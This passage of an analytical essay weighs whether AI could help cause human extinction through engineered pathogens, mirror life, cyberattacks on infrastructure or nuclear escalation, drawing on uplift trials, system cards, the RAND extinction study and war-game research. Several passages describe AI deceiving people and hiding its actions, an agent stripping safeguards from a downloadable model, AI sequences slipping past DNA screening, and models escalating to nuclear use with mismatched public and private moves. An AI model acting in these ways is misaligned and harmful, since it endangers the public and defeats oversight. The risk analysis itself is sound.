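Models have improved a great deal since then. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's current flagship model a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for experts. The new model scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra and did worse on two other biology tests, so SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability.

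The 61% figure excludes questions the model refused to answer and comes from a version with the outer safety filters turned off. That version refused only 2.1% of requests on a test of hazardous assistance. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had already refused every request.

| Study | Participants | With AI | Without AI | Main uncertainty |
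|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | 5.2% completed three tasks | 6.6% completed them | Too few successes to detect a moderate effect |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices in a laboratory | 3 of 5 succeeded first time | 1 of 5 succeeded first time | Very small groups, with expert help |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology test | Novices at a computer | 27.7% | 5.1% | Whether better answers lead to better laboratory work |
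| SecureBio, virology test | GPT-6.2 Astra alone | 61% | 21.6% (experts) | How much of this ability a novice can use |

Exam questions are also tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that biologists routinely deal with failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, while existing tests often use images that scientists selected for publication. OpenAI therefore built a benchmark in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. This is closer to the help a confused beginner needs, but the agents still don't do the physical work.

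A model that scores 61% is likely to give better advice than the ones Active Site tested, but how much more often novices would succeed with it is unknown. The 2025 models already beat most experts on the virology test, yet the people using them in the laboratory fell far short of the forecasts. But the reanalysis found that some of the failures came from mistakes that newer models avoid. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, and Righetti proposes running similar trials about twice a year.

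### More attackers or worse weapons

The risk of extinction depends partly on whether AI helps novices or experts. Novice uplift lets unskilled people do what experts already can, so it mainly adds attackers and raises the number of working weapons of known kinds. Expert uplift lets experts do what nobody could do before, so it could also produce weapons that are more likely to cause worldwide mass death and less likely to leave survivors.

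Suppose an attack with a known weapon had a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. If AI allowed novices to carry out 100 such attacks, they would kill an appalling number of people, but the total chance of ending humanity would be about one in 10,000. A single attack with a new weapon that had a one-in-ten chance would be a thousand times as likely to do so. These numbers are invented, and many attacks at once could overwhelm a response that would have contained each separately. But if no known weapon could kill everyone, more attackers would add little to the risk of extinction unless their attacks made one another much worse.

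Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that it measured uplift to novices, which is the less relevant kind. They say experts will benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. If developers wait until novices succeed in a trial before they strengthen their safeguards, trained people may already have had dangerous help for a long time. Some past attackers did have scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry.

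Novices far outnumber experts, so they might account for most successful attacks even if AI helped each of them very little. This is a strong reason to measure how much AI helps novices if the concern is an attack that kills millions, but a weaker one if the concern is extinction.

Many potential attackers fall between novice and expert. A person with a biology degree and some laboratory practice could follow good advice much better than the trial's participants, and might need help with only one or two difficult steps. Half the participants were studying biological sciences, but all had very little hands-on experience, so the trial cannot show how much AI would help a more practised group.

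Uplift is hard to measure in trained people because they differ so much from one another. The critics suggest having each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's results. This would show whether AI makes biologists faster or more reliable at familiar work, but not whether it could help them invent something new. Righetti points out that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, that experts are harder to recruit, and that dangerous research requires stricter oversight.

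There is some evidence that AI helps experts write better plans for a biological catastrophe. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. The evaluators judged none of the plans fully viable, and the trial did not test laboratory work.

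OpenAI's risk ratings separate the two kinds of help. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework used "High" for models that could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and "Critical" for models that could, among other things, help experts develop highly dangerous new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for the two levels. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

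*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a section about a test in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to suggest novel biological threats. They concluded that it was weak at this and had trouble combining known ideas into creative or new scenarios. This is reassuring about users who hope the model will supply the idea. But the experts deliberately used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so the test did not measure how much the model could help an expert who already had an idea and worked on it for months.

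The card also describes early attempts to measure scientific ability more directly. In one test, the model predicts which hypotheses an unpublished experiment will support. In another, it tries to devise new methods in computational biology. In a third, it carries out several weeks of simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms in a well-equipped facility. Turner quotes no scores for these tests, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result in the laboratory simulation would be concerning.

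### Coding agents and biological design tools

Besides chatbots, an attacker could get help from the specialised models that biologists use to predict the shapes of proteins or learn patterns from genetic sequences. Researchers used to treat the two as separate risks. They expected chatbots to "raise the floor" by making existing knowledge accessible to novices, and biological models to "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argues that coding agents, AI systems that write software and carry out long tasks, are breaking down this division.

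An AI agent can operate a biological AI model for someone who would not know how to use it. It can also let an expert try far more designs, so agents may increase both what novices can do and the most that experts can do. Agents could also remove safeguards from models that anyone can download, or help build new models for harmful purposes. In a small experiment by Righetti and colleagues, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to undo a safety measure in one such downloadable model over a weekend. They think the danger from that model is low, since other public models already perform better.

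SecureBio also tested whether AI agents could recreate published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the original performance, depending on the tool. If an agent can rebuild a tool from its description, keeping the original software private offers less protection. But rebuilding a tool is much easier than inventing a more powerful one, and a better design tool does not by itself produce a working weapon.

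The main limit may be data. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, probably cost about $1 million to train in 2021, and Righetti and colleagues estimate that training it on current hardware could cost as little as $50,000. The database of known structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took scientists decades to build. A coding agent can lower the training cost further, but it can't supply data from experiments that nobody has done.

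Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong constraint, but they are uncertain, because some harmful abilities might require only a small, specialised dataset. Agents could also assemble useful data from results now scattered across many publications, and medical research will keep producing more. If a new weapon required new experiments, the attacker would need laboratories, trained staff and time as well as a capable model.

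## Whether any weapon could kill everyone

The third factor in the chain is the probability that a working weapon causes mass death worldwide. A weapon can work as its maker intended and still kill only a few people before health authorities contain the outbreak. Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death, because a few thousand survivors in one remote region might be enough to continue the species.

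### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines how hard it would be to kill everyone. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their work is also useful for studying misuse, because a human attacker with an obedient AI would face most of the same physical obstacles.

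The team counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of society. Vermeer is sceptical of forecasts that put a number on the chance of extinction, so the team worked out what an attacker would have to do with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to cause it.

Nuclear weapons did not meet the standard. Even if someone could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer and colleagues think the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, though the resulting famine could kill far more people than the blasts. Even attacks on the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

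The team could neither show that pathogens were a likely extinction risk nor rule them out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly 100% of the people it infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. But an attacker would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

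Climate change came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could leave no habitable place on Earth. Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move as far as the poles. The report calls the industrial gases a true extinction threat but says it is unclear what AI would add. An attacker would also need to produce the gases on an enormous scale and hide the production from international monitors. No terrorist group has anything like that capacity, and a government that used it would kill its own population.

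Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that the attempt would fail if any one were missing:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to continue without human support once society began to collapse

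Computers depend on power stations and repair crews, so an AI that killed most of humanity would probably shut down before it could kill the rest. Human attackers would have a similar problem, since they need food and electricity and could die from their own weapon.

The team also concluded that extinction is not a plausible outcome unless someone deliberately seeks it. This seems to conflict with Torres's view that far more people could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than on purpose. If somebody has to hunt down the last survivors, a leak or a miscalculation could kill billions but would probably not cause extinction. Torres could still be right about a weapon that needed no follow-up, such as the heat-trapping gases, but nobody would make hundreds of millions of tonnes of them by mistake.

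The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods. This is a fair criticism, because a survey of known weapons can't rule out unknown ones. Martin, for example, suggests that AI could make a total war worse by producing new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. But such a survey also gives us no reason to think unknown weapons exist.

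The Observatory also argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the other 9 million surrendered. An AI that had taken control in this way could exterminate people later by any means and at any speed. A human dictator could do the same, but dictators usually want subjects. The objection shows that extinction may not require an extraordinary weapon, but it is not evidence that anyone could make one.

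### Why the last survivors are hard to reach

Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99% of people. Out of 8.2 billion, 0.01% would survive, which is 820,000 people. The calculation assumes that everyone catches the disease, but a real one would miss some people. The number of survivors depends on both its reach and its lethality:

survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

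| Share of people infected | Share of the infected who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 99% | 100% | 82 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.99% | 100% | 820,000 |
| 99.99994% | 100% | about 5,000 |

Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave 82 million people alive if one person in a hundred escaped infection. To leave only 5,000 alive, it would have to infect all but one person in every 1.6 million.

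Several diseases released together could be more lethal than any one of them. Suppose that two diseases each infected everyone and each killed 99% of people, and that surviving one made no difference to the chance of surviving the other. Only 1% of 1%, or 820,000 people, would survive both. But a village that no infected person ever visited would escape every disease, however many were released. Extra diseases could kill people who would have recovered from the first, but would do little to reach the people it missed.

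Isolated groups are the main obstacle to extinction by disease. Some communities already have little contact with outsiders. Others would cut themselves off once they understood the danger, and the deadlier the disease, the stronger their reasons to do so. A pandemic also depends on travellers to carry it, so it would lose its quickest way to reach new people once most pilots and sailors were dead or in hiding.

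The RAND team notes that a pathogen might not need to be more than 99% lethal if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. This would kill survivors in large settlements, but not those scattered across islands, mountains and forests. The team adds that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity might die out later even if the attack left enough people to recover. That possibility depends on whether survivors could rebuild, not on how many people the attack killed directly.

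### How an engineered disease might be worse

80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* argues that advanced biotechnology could soon make it possible to create pandemics that kill more than half of all people, and perhaps everyone. Evolution favours pathogens that reproduce and spread, and a pathogen that killed all its hosts would die out with them. A human designer would not have to care about the pathogen's long-term survival. The fact that no natural disease has come close to killing everyone therefore doesn't prove that an engineered one couldn't.

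Slow detection could make such a disease more dangerous, because people isolate themselves only when they know there is something to avoid. If the disease spread widely before anyone recognised it, it would already be inside many towns that would otherwise have closed their borders. Communities with very few visitors would still have a good chance of escaping.

Most official planning concerns far smaller disasters. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, describes an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative held for senior leaders in February 2025. In the exercise, a fictional extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus that infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million. O'Prey and Teran call this a plausible near-term risk and say that AI is increasing both the maximum harm people could do and the number of people able to do harm. Yet 60 million deaths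 would be about 0.7% of humanity, and the exercise doesn't indicate how a group that could cause such a pandemic could kill everyone else.

#### Viruses that AI has designed

There is now evidence that AI can design a working virus. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* describes an experiment at Stanford University and the Arc Institute. The researchers used two AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The models were trained on more than 2 million bacteriophage genomes, and the researchers used a well-known bacteriophage as a template. Of nearly 300 designs, 16 worked and could kill *E. coli*, including strains that had become resistant to the template virus. The team hopes to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

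Writing a whole genome is much harder than changing a single gene, because all the genes have to work together. But Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the new viruses are more than 90% similar to known bacteriophages and harm only *E. coli*. An extinction weapon would have to spread among people more effectively than natural diseases and kill many more of those it infected. The experiment did not test whether AI could design anything with either property.

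The researchers could also test their designs on bacteria in a laboratory and keep the few that worked. An attacker could not run a trial pandemic, so they would have to release a new disease without knowing how it would spread through billions of people. A mistake might make the disease much less dangerous than they expected.

The developers deliberately left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* notes that one of the models, Evo 2, did poorly in its developers' tests on proteins from viruses that infect humans. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, two public health researchers whom Kovac quotes, warn that further training could partly undo this safeguard, but say nobody knows how easily or completely.

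It is also unclear how fast these abilities will improve. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers can't yet say whether a model would need data on a particular family of viruses or could work from viral genomes in general. They also don't know how long models would take to go from early signs of ability to full command of viral design. The bacteriophage study first appeared in September 2025, almost a year before *Science* published it, so the published result is already old by AI standards. The study makes a new human pathogen easier to imagine, but it provides little evidence about whether one could reach isolated groups.

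#### Mirror life

A mirror organism might be able to reach them. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, explains that many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses mainly one form of each of its basic building blocks, and mirror life would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made any, but Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, write that scientists might be able to within 10 to 30 years.

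The concern is mostly about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria might not be able to infect them. If mirror bacteria could live in soil and water and infect plants and animals as well as people, a remote community might not be safe even if no infected person ever arrived, and it could also lose its crops.

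CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists have publicly warned of the danger mirror biology poses to living things. According to Cara, some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible want to ban or heavily restrict the research.

Nobody knows how well mirror bacteria would spread, because many nutrients in nature have the wrong shape for them to use and their spread can't be tested without first making them. A state that wanted its own people to survive would also have no use for them. But if AI greatly speeds up biology, they could take less than 10 to 30 years to create, and a future attacker would need only one organism that could live in the wild. Of the biological threats researchers have described, mirror bacteria give the clearest reason to doubt that isolation would always protect some people.

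### Why many doubt that disease could cause extinction

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) reviews the book's arguments for these figures and finds that they give very little support to either.

Past plagues suggest that societies can survive enormous losses. The great bubonic plagues killed 25% to 50% of people in the regions they struck, but did not cause civilisation to collapse across a whole continent. Ord takes this as a sign that humanity would probably survive a similar death rate worldwide. Thorstad adds that disease has caused only one confirmed extinction of a mammal, a species of rat on Christmas Island. The rats lived only on that small island, whereas humans live almost everywhere.

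Ord argues from the fossil record that natural causes of every kind cannot have carried an extinction risk above 0.1% per century, because humanity and similar species have lasted too long. This is good evidence about natural diseases, but nobody was designing diseases during that time, so we can't infer from it how much worse an engineered one could be. Crowded cities and air travel have also raised the risk since then, while medicine has lowered it.

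The Soviet biological weapons programme was one large test of whether scientists can make diseases more dangerous than natural ones. According to Ord, it employed 9,000 scientists at its height and tried to make diseases more infectious, more lethal and harder to treat. Thorstad replies that Ord leaves out how far the programme fell short, and quotes a weapons expert who judged that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a war, or even of a battle.

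The Soviet failure shows that money and trained staff do not quickly produce a much better pathogen. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because an army needs a weapon that it can store, aim and control, while a person who wanted to kill everyone would not care about control. The programme also lacked AI and today's tools for reading and writing genomes.

Many specialists are more doubtful than Ord. Thorstad cites a report of about 1,000 pages that the US government commissioned in 2014 on gain-of-function research, experiments that give pathogens new abilities. The report did not mention existential risk, and the largest death toll in its models was 80 million, about 1% of humanity. Thorstad also cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who called it a myth that synthetic biology could produce radically new pathogens. They expected any real attack to use a second-rate strain and crude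 methods.

All of this expert opinion dates from before AI wrote a working viral genome. That result is a reason to be less confident than Jefferson and colleagues were, though it does not refute them, since a virus that is 90% similar to a known one is hardly radical. They were also describing what terrorists were likely to do with the technology of the time, so someone could agree with them and still worry about what a state laboratory might do in 2035.

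Thorstad wrote that nobody thinks 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. In a comment on Thorstad's post, Steven Byrnes replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19. This is a fair correction, but it does not supply the missing evidence for Ord's number.

Thorstad complains that people who believe in a high risk seldom say exactly what the threat is. They have a good reason to be vague, since a convincing description of an extinction weapon might help somebody build one. But outsiders then can't check the claim, so it should carry less weight than one that has survived criticism. Thorstad makes a good case that 1 in 30 is unsupported, but this doesn't establish any particular lower figure, such as one in a million.

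### Whether defences would limit the deaths

Preventing extinction is much easier than preventing a pandemic. If defences protected only one person in every 10,000, 820,000 people would survive. Masks, shelters and closed borders could therefore fail to protect almost everyone and still prevent extinction. The protected people would need enough food, water and spare parts to outlast the disease, so a shelter with a month of supplies might only delay their deaths.

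Some of the most useful defences, such as good respirators and filtered air, work even against airborne germs that nobody has identified. If each infected person would normally infect R others, an outbreak shrinks when precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those infections. That means more than two thirds for a disease with an R of 3, and more than 90% for one with an R of 10. Thorstad cites an estimate that strict limits on movement and contact in Wuhan and the rest of Hubei province may have cut COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020.

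These measures work much better if they start early. If cases double every three days, an outbreak grows from 1,000 cases to about 1 million in a month. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises in which 119 participants, including senior government officials, had to respond to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus while states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Participants chose better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. Gavi describes a British programme that analyses the genetic material in samples, so scientists do not have to know in advance which pathogen they are looking for.

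Vaccines take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccine approvals came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one case would become 8.2 billion in about 100 days. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour and fewer people remain to infect, but the calculation shows why vaccines cannot be the only defence. People would need protective equipment and clean air to survive until a vaccine arrived, and governments would have to buy the equipment for both before the attack.

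Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders by checking the sequence and the customer before they deliver. This lowers the chance that an attacker gets a working weapon, the second factor in the chain, but it doesn't help once someone has released one. Ord estimated in 2020 that companies screened only about 80% of orders. An attacker would try to avoid companies that screen, so the protection may be much less than 80%.

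AI could also make dangerous orders harder to recognise. According to Pappas, Microsoft found in 2025 that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could get past the screening software, and developers hurried out patches. Gavi suggests future software should consider what a sequence might do as well as which known pathogen it resembles. Laws may close some of the gaps between companies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes how screening in the United States is moving from voluntary practice to government action, with similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign companies want access to the American market.

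Strong defences might also discourage an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention, detection, response and recovery with attribution, which means identifying who was responsible. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) likewise calls for several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced. Fear of discovery should deter a government that expects retaliation, but it would do little to deter somebody who wanted to die along with everyone else. Defences against such a person have to physically stop the attack or limit its harm.

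### Why AI may help attackers first

In the long run AI might help defenders more than attackers, by finding outbreaks sooner and designing treatments within days, but there could be a dangerous period before then. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a post on an online forum, argues that even a leading scientist who wanted to kill everyone could not make a suitable pathogen today, because nobody knows enough biology. If AI fitted a century of progress into ten years, the necessary knowledge might exist by 2036. Even if every AI system refused to help with weapons, a person could use knowledge from ordinary medical research. Governments would also have much less time to notice each new danger and respond.

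The post treats the balance between offence and defence as irrelevant, because the ability to build such a weapon would rise from zero to above zero. But being able to make a pathogen is not the same as being able to kill everyone with it. Good masks and surveillance might save humanity from a pathogen that could otherwise have ended it. The balance therefore still matters a great deal, as long as defenders can use their share of the new knowledge in time.

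Several people who replied to the post made this objection. One pointed to computer security, where Anthropic's Mythos model could find serious flaws in software but a careful release gave defenders time to repair them first. Another thought that defenders have a natural advantage in computer security but doubted that they have one in biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines within hours, while a new vaccine has to go through trials and then be given to billions of people, some of whom will refuse it. An attacker has no safety rules to follow and needs only one successful release of a pathogen.

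Attackers also have slow physical work to do. Most novices in the Active Site trial could not complete three basic laboratory tasks in eight weeks, with or without AI. But an attacker has to finish the work only once, in one place, while defenders have to equip and protect people all over the world. If AI speeds up design more than manufacturing, trials and construction, attackers are likely to gain more from it than defenders at first.

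How long such a lead would last depends partly on what people choose to build. Another reply to the post suggested directing AI towards monitoring and early warning instead of speeding up all of biology equally. Respirators, air filters and food stores need no scientific breakthrough, so governments could have them ready before any new weapon exists. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled attack on the scale people fear, so experts have little evidence to settle how worried we should be. An early lead for attackers would matter most for pandemics that kill millions. To cause extinction, attackers would also need a way to reach people who had isolated themselves, and faster research alone would not give them one, except perhaps by leading to something like mirror life.

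## Cyberattacks and nuclear war

A cyberattack can reach a computer on any continent within seconds, but it can harm only people who depend on computers. Remote villages that grow their own food would be hard to infect with a disease and would suffer least from a failed power grid. A hacker who wanted to end humanity would have to damage networked societies so badly that everyone else died too, or set off a weapon that someone else had built.

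### From an intrusion to a long blackout

The worst damage would probably begin with a power failure. Without electricity, pumps stop delivering clean water, refrigerated food spoils, and shops can't take card payments. Hospitals can run on generators until the diesel runs out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes coordinated attacks on power, finance, transport and health care as a worst case for AI-enabled hacking, because a failure in one system can spread to the others. People would die of thirst, disease, cold and eventually hunger, so the death toll would depend mostly on how long the failure lasted.

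So far, repair crews have worked quickly. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did far more damage, which the Federation puts at over $10 billion worldwide. It wiped most of the computers at the shipping company Maersk, whose staff improvised ways to take bookings while they rebuilt the network in about ten days. An intact copy of some crucial data helped them. It survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline before the malware reached it.

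Repairs would take much longer if an attack destroyed machinery. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. A large electrical transformer can take more than a year to replace, and if several countries lost many at once, they would compete for the same spares. Operating a grid manually also requires staff who still know how. But power companies use different equipment and software, so an attacker would have to succeed against many separate systems and then stop engineers from disconnecting and restarting them.

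People also depend on networks to very different degrees. About 1.4 billion people live in high-income countries. If a long network failure killed half of them, the 700 million deaths would far exceed the toll of any war in history but would be only 8.5% of humanity. Deaths could also be very high in poorer countries, many of which import grain, fuel, fertiliser and medicine. But hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity at home, and many farmers could still feed their families.

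80,000 Hours offers no data for its judgement that cyberattacks alone would not come near extinction, but what we know about their economic costs supports it. The Federation puts the economic damage from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion, about a thousand times its figure for NotPetya, and humanity was never close to extinction in the pandemic. Money is a poor measure of deaths, and several continents have never lost power for months, so we should be less sure about the death toll than about human survival. An attacker who relied on AI could also lose access to it, because data centres need electricity and communications.

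### What AI can do for hackers and defenders

AI became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. Early in the year, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* reported that systems lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The report's finding was out of date by December.

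The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a post by a British government body that tests advanced models, describes an attack on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

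The task was easier because the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against a power company whose staff were trying to stop it.

The pace of improvement is also uncertain, though clearly fast. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long human experts would need for tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even that trend. Both completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the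 tests had become too easy to measure them properly.

Safeguards on a closed model offer little protection once anyone can download and modify a comparable one. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* puts leading downloadable models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, anyone could have a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027.

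Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. None of these attacks exploited a new kind of weakness. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. However, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change what they want. Criminals who demand ransoms, for example, need their victims to survive and pay.

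Defenders benefit as well. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on much of the world's computing equipment, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But a fix protects only those who install it, and a water company may be unable to shut down its control system for every new fix. An NCSC official quoted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) thinks attackers will gain more because they can use AI more freely.

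These developments make damaging attacks on infrastructure more likely, perhaps many at once. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker could keep the power off for months, because engineers can still restore it by closing switches by hand, even if a model can break into a network in five hours.

### How hacking or a false alarm could lead to nuclear war

80,000 Hours thinks that any existential risk from cyberattacks would most likely come through another weapon. Nuclear arsenals are the clearest case, because a small group that could never build one might provoke a state into using its own. The group might only need to convince one nuclear power that another had attacked.

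False alarms have happened without hackers. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false. The Federation of American Scientists worries that AI could make a mistake like this harder to recognise. An AI system may combine data from many sources and give a confident answer that nobody can trace to its causes. Officers might trust it too much, especially if they have only minutes to decide.

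An intrusion into a nuclear command system could be dangerous even if the intruder could not launch any weapons. A government that found hackers in its nuclear communications might be unable to tell whether they were spying or preparing to disable its weapons. If it feared losing the ability to retaliate, it might use its weapons while it still could. Conventional attacks on radar stations or command posts could cause the same fear when those sites also serve nuclear forces.

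According to the Federation of American Scientists, the most important way AI affects stability between nuclear powers is by speeding up decisions. If one side can detect a threat and respond within minutes, its rival may feel it has to be just as fast. Advisers then have less time to check the evidence or argue against an attack, and a leader who waits may look weak. If a country fires a missile and then discovers that the warning was wrong, it cannot undo the strike.

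Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons; Israel and North Korea have not. Human control protects against a faulty machine only if the person deciding has other evidence and time to consider it. AI could also make false alarms rarer by improving the detection of real launches. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether AI will substantially raise the risk of war in the short term.

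Other military uses of AI seem less likely to cause a disaster on this scale. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) argue that autonomous weapons are unlikely to become a global catastrophic risk soon, because they are expensive and countries could produce too few of them. They see a much greater danger in combining AI with nuclear weapons. However, they count as few as one million deaths across several regions, about 0.01% of humanity, as a global catastrophe.

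### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments are beginning to use language models in defence work, so researchers have tested what the models recommend in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions.

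| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These rates are high, but all-out war was rare and usually accidental. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation escalated a lesser nuclear action it had chosen. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often under time pressure, in every game with a deadline compared with 17% of open-ended games.

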